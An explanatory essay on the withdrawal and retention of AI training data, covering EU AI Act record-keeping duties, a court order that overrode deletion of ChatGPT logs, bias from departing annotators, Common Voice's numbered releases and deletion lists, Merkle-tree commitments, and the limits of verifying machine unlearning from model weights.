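The EU AI Act mostly requires developers to keep documents about their data, not the data itself. *Article 11* requires a company to write technical documentation for a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, before putting it on the market. The documentation describes the training data in general terms, including where the company got it and how people labelled it. *Article 18* lists the records the company must keep for 10 years after the system goes on the market. These include the technical documentation and papers on quality management and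 legal compliance, but not datasets.

A lab could therefore delete the annotator's 2,000 comparisons and still meet these duties if it kept a description of the dataset and the labelling procedure. Ten years later, an investigator could read the instructions the annotators followed but not their answers.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts. Makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had documentation duties since 2 August 2025, a date the amendments did not change. They have until 2 August 2027 to document models that were already on the market. They must describe the type and origin of their training data and publish a summary of it,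 as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. A developer based outside the EU must usually appoint a representative there, who must keep the technical documentation available to regulators for 10 years after the model goes on the market. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to keep theirs for 10 years.

Regulators who supervise high-risk systems can demand access to the training datasets that still exist. The 2026 amendments also let the European Commission's AI Office order a company to keep any data and documents the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. With some exceptions, this power covers systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, as with ChatGPT and Claude. If the data hasn't already been deleted, such an order would probably take priority over an erasure request, since the GDPR exempts data that a company needs in order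 to meet a legal obligation under EU law.

Another amendment lets companies process sensitive data, such as people's religion, to detect and correct bias if no other data would do. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A lab could therefore check whether its reward model treats religious annotators' judgments fairly, but it could not keep the data on their religion for anyone who wanted to repeat the check.

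### A court order that overrode deletion

Courts can make a company keep data that its users have asked it to delete. The New York Times and other publishers suing OpenAI over copyright wanted it to preserve ChatGPT's output logs as possible evidence. In January 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, refused to make the company keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI did not commit to doing so. On 13 May, Wang ordered the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user or a privacy law called for deletion (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025).

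OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says that the company normally deletes chats from its systems within 30 days of a user deleting them. The order covered its free service, most paid plans and most developers who build on its models. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, or customers with contracts under which OpenAI stores nothing. Companies with the right contract could therefore still rely on deletion, but a woman who had told ChatGPT about her abortion on a personal account could not.

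OpenAI's general duty to preserve logs ended on 26 September 2025 under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). OpenAI agreed to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also agreed to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to websites the publishers had named.

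The publishers' concern was reasonable, because a company accused of wrongdoing should not decide which evidence survives. But most of the users had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and they had deleted their chats on the understanding that they would disappear. A developer that promises to delete contributors' data should also tell them that a court may prevent it.

The order required OpenAI only to store the logs. According to OpenAI, it kept them in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open, and it could use them only to meet its legal obligations. A developer can therefore stop training on someone's data and still preserve it as evidence. Many contributors who withdraw would probably accept that, although some would not.

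### When one group leaves

Withdrawals can also bias the data that remains, even if nobody intends it. Suppose 1,000 people rate a certain kind of answer, and the developer blocks such answers if at least 58 per cent of raters call them harmful. Half the raters belong to a group in which 70 per cent call the answers harmful, and the other half to a group in which 50 per cent do. In total, 350 + 250 = 600 raters, or 60 per cent, call the answers harmful, so the developer blocks them.

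Then 200 people leave the first group, perhaps because they have learned that the lab supplies an army. If their views are typical of the group, they take 140 "harmful" votes with them. The first group now has 210 such votes out of 300, and the second still has 250 out of 500. The combined total is 460 out of 800, or 57.5 per cent, so the model stops blocking the answers. This change happens once 167 people have left. Nobody has changed their mind, and those who left objected to the lab's client rather than its rule.

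The developer can correct this by giving each group half the weight, as before. The average of 70 and 50 is 60, so the rule stands. The 300 people who remain now represent 500, which makes the estimate slightly less precise. But to reweight the groups, the developer has to know which group each person belongs to. If the groups are religious, the developer may have had to delete that information after its last bias check.

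Weighting works poorly if the people who leave differ from the rest of their group. Suppose 180 of the 200 who left had called the answers harmful. Then 170 of the remaining 300 called them harmful, or 56.7 per cent, and the weighted average is 53.3 per cent. The fall from 70 to 56.7 per cent should make the developer suspicious, but the developer will notice the fall only if it kept the earlier figure.

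### Numbered releases and deletion lists

Numbering each version of a dataset lets researchers say exactly what they used, even after people withdraw. Mozilla has done this for years with Common Voice, its collection of volunteers' speech. Each release has a number and a cut-off date, and later recordings go into the next one. Numbering also helps when a release contains errors. After some demographic information in release 6.0 was assigned incorrectly, Mozilla published a corrected version, so anyone who had studied bias with the faulty release could repeat the work.

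Volunteers can ask Mozilla to delete their recordings, but it tells them to do so before they delete their profile, because afterwards it cannot link the recordings to them. It also warns that "data integrity issues" may prevent it from honouring every request. A published standard for refusals would be fairer to volunteers. *A Framework for Ethical Data Removal from Language Resources*, by Luger, Mosquera-Gómez and colleagues, proposes a procedure that hosts of such collections could follow when deciding whether to remove data.

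When people have already downloaded a dataset, the publisher needs a deletion list that tells them which records to drop, and a way to reach them. According to the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *MCV (Common Voice)*, which relies on the project's own account, Common Voice keeps a list of downloaders to honour the right to be forgotten. Deletions sometimes reach other projects. In *MCV_train_list_update* on Hugging Face, m-wosik removed entries from a training list because volunteers had asked Common Voice to take the clips down.

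Partial updates make deletion lists more important. In October 2022, the Mozilla Foundation introduced smaller downloads that contain only the clips added since the last release (*Announcing*). Someone who adds one of these to an old copy of the dataset will keep every clip that volunteers have since withdrawn, unless the download comes with a deletion list.

Old releases of Mozilla's Common Voice dataset help researchers reproduce results, but they may still contain recordings that volunteers have since withdrawn. Mozilla began offering the oldest releases by email request, then put them back on its website because the requests had not worked as well as it had hoped (Mozilla, *Need an old version of the dataset?*). Since October 2025, Mozilla has required downloaders to open an account and accept its terms, and researchers who need a particular version can ask for it. The terms for the March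 2026 English release (Common Voice, 2026) forbid resharing the dataset. The ban makes withdrawal more effective, but it also prevents researchers from giving a critic the exact copy behind a published result.

Numbered releases and deletion lists together provide a clear history of what changed. They can't force anyone to delete a copy, and they may draw attention to the people who withdrew, because anyone with two releases can compare them and find the missing records.

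### Totals and archives that outlast the records

A developer can publish totals before anyone withdraws. If it has reported that 350 of the group's original 500 members called an answer harmful, an auditor can still see this after 200 members leave, and can tell whether the departures changed the balance. The total contains nothing about any particular person. But the auditor can't use it to answer a new question, such as whether older members disagreed with younger ones.

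Common Voice publishes the number of speakers and clips by age, gender and accent. The March 2026 English release has 99,724 speakers, but only 21.9 per cent stated their gender. If women withdrew more often than men, an auditor could see this in the totals only for that minority. Totals for very small groups can also compromise privacy. The release lists nine speakers with a South Atlantic accent, and if the next one lists eight, their neighbours may be able to guess who left. Publishers can avoid this by merging small groups, but an auditor then can't separately examine the people for whom a model may work worst.

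A restricted archive preserves much more. The lab moves withdrawn records to a separate store that auditors can open under fixed conditions but its training staff cannot use. OpenAI's store of ChatGPT logs had some of these features, although the company controlled it and created it for a lawsuit. Contributors would have more reason to trust an archive if an outside body ran it and recorded every access.

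With such an archive, auditors could rerun training, look for bias and investigate incidents, but the contributor's data would not be erased. The annotator who objects to a military client might accept this, because she mainly wants the lab to stop using her judgments. A testimony donor who fears that a relative will read her story would object strongly, since a thief could steal it from the archive or a court could order its disclosure. A lab could reasonably archive comparisons and delete testimony by default, and let each person choose otherwise.

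EU law also limits such archives. If a contributor has a valid right to erasure, the lab can keep her records only under an exception, such as those for research or legal claims. When a company processes sensitive data to detect bias under the AI Act's new rule, other parties may not access that data. An outside auditor would therefore need another legal basis to see data on annotators' religion.

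### Commitments and withdrawal windows

A cryptographic commitment records what a dataset contained without revealing it. The developer puts the data through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Changing a single vote produces a completely different string, so the developer could not quietly replace its training data after an incident. Common Voice has published such strings for its datasets since June 2020.

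A single hash for the whole file is not much use after a deletion, because the remaining records no longer match it. A Merkle tree solves this problem. The lab hashes each comparison, then hashes those hashes in pairs, repeats this until one hash is left, and publishes that last hash, called the root. When it deletes a comparison, it keeps that comparison's hash, so an auditor can still check every other record against the root. For 200,000 comparisons, proving that one of them belonged to the set takes 18 further hashes.

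The stored hash could reveal a deleted vote. A simple comparison has only two possible outcomes, so anyone who knows the prompt and both answers could compute the hash for each outcome and see which matches. To prevent this, the lab can add a long random number to each record before hashing it, and destroy the number when it deletes the record. The investigator of the fatal dose could then confirm that the pharmacist's records had once been in the dataset, but not learn what she had decided.

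Timing prevents some of these conflicts. The EDPB suggests an opt-out window before training. The developer could end this window on a published date, and on that date fix the dataset, publish its root and start training. Withdrawals before then would leave no gap in the model's records. Common Voice aims to release its dataset every three months, and in early 2022 its cut-off dates fell one to three weeks before the release.

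If a lab trains once a year, a contributor who withdraws the day after the cut-off will influence each new model for another year. The window also helps least when people learn something new, such as the name of a military client, after training has started. And it cannot extend the GDPR's deadlines, so a lab that owes someone erasure must delete the stored records even if its next training run is months away. After that, an auditor has only the published totals and the root for those records.

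### Why the weights cannot prove removal

A lab might promise to leave an annotator's data out of its next model, then release the old model under a new name. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows why an auditor can't rely on the weights alone to discover this.

Each training step averages the adjustments computed from the records in one batch, and different batches can give almost the same average. A dishonest lab could therefore keep the old model and write a false training log, replacing each batch that contained the annotator's comparisons with a batch of other people's records that gives nearly the same adjustment. An auditor who reran the logged steps would get nearly the same weights, and would have to accept the small differences because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different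 hardware.

Thudi and colleagues made such substitutions for standard models and datasets. They conclude that training with or without a person's data can produce the same weights, so a developer can prove only which procedure it followed, and only if that procedure was designed for outside inspection.

Preference data may make this trick easier. If 60 people preferred answer A to answer B, the lab can list one person's vote in place of another's, and the adjustment to the model will be identical. A careful auditor could catch this by counting, because some people's votes would appear in the log twice.

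For other kinds of data, good substitutes may be very rare. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that the set of possible records that would work as substitutes has size at most ε^((d−r)/2). Here ε is the error the auditor accepts, d is the number of values that describe a record, and r is roughly the number of directions in which a record can change without much effect on the adjustment. If ε is 0.01 and d − r is 20, the limit is 10^−20, so a lab that tried records at random would almost never find one. This is reassuring for images or long texts, but less so for votes, because many people give exactly the same answer.

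An auditor could test the model's behaviour instead, for example by trying to get it to repeat a donor's story. However, *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of such tests, warns that a dishonest provider controls the whole training process and can adjust the final model to pass them. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) adds that the auditor sees only the outputs the provider chooses to return. It recommends examining the model's internal states, although ordinary updates change these too. It also reports that, as of November 2026, no method of checking was both accurate and widely applicable.

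The most convincing comparison would be with a model retrained without the withdrawn data. But Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that retraining requires the entire training set. For this comparison, an auditor checking that one annotator's judgments are gone therefore needs all the other annotators' data to be available. Some behavioural tests also need the withdrawn records, which the lab should have deleted by then. The annotator could help by keeping the copy she got through an access request.

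Checking the training as it happens is more promising. Before training, the lab would publish the root of a dataset that excludes the annotator's records. It would save the model's weights at every step, and an auditor would rerun a few steps chosen at random. If the lab had secretly used her 2,000 comparisons, they would have affected about 47 per cent of the steps, and ten random checks would include at least one of those steps 99.8 per cent of the time. To avoid detection, the lab would need a very good substitute for her comparisons. For a user whose single click affected one of 3,125 steps, even 100 checks would miss that step about 97 per cent of the time.

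The auditor in this scheme reads many other people's judgments. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes how to avoid this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without showing the data. The method includes defences against two known ways of finding substitute records, by random sampling and by choosing the most similar remaining ones. Such proofs usually take far more computing than the calculation itself, so they are hard to use for large models.

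### Records that help contributors and auditors

Withdrawal can require deleting a record that an audit may need, but both depend on being able to trace the record to its contributor while it exists. A lab that can find an annotator's comparisons to delete them can also find them to check for bias. Because PRISM and PluriHarms linked each person's scores, Ghafouri and colleagues could measure how often people contradicted themselves. Without that link, they would have seen disagreement but could not have told whether it was between people or within one person.

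Traceable records also make mistakes easier to repair. Suppose the organisers of a public consultation discover that one person controlled 40 of its 1,000 accounts. If a code links each vote to an account, they can remove the false votes and count again. If they have destroyed that link, they must either accept a count they know to be wrong or repeat the consultation.

A record of which dataset releases went into each model would also help labs. If a vendor admitted that some annotators had let a chatbot do their work for several weeks, the lab could look up which models were trained on data from those weeks and decide which to retrain. The same record would let the lab tell an annotator which models were trained on her judgments. A developer that refuses withdrawal requests because it can't find one person's data would also struggle to investigate a bad batch.

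Traceability puts privacy at risk, because a thief who steals both the coded judgments and the list of names learns what each person thinks. Storing them separately reduces that risk. In the example of the 100 annotators, the cooperative could hold the names while the lab and its auditors saw only codes. A member who wanted to leave would ask the cooperative to send the lab her code, and the lab would delete or archive her records without learning who she was.
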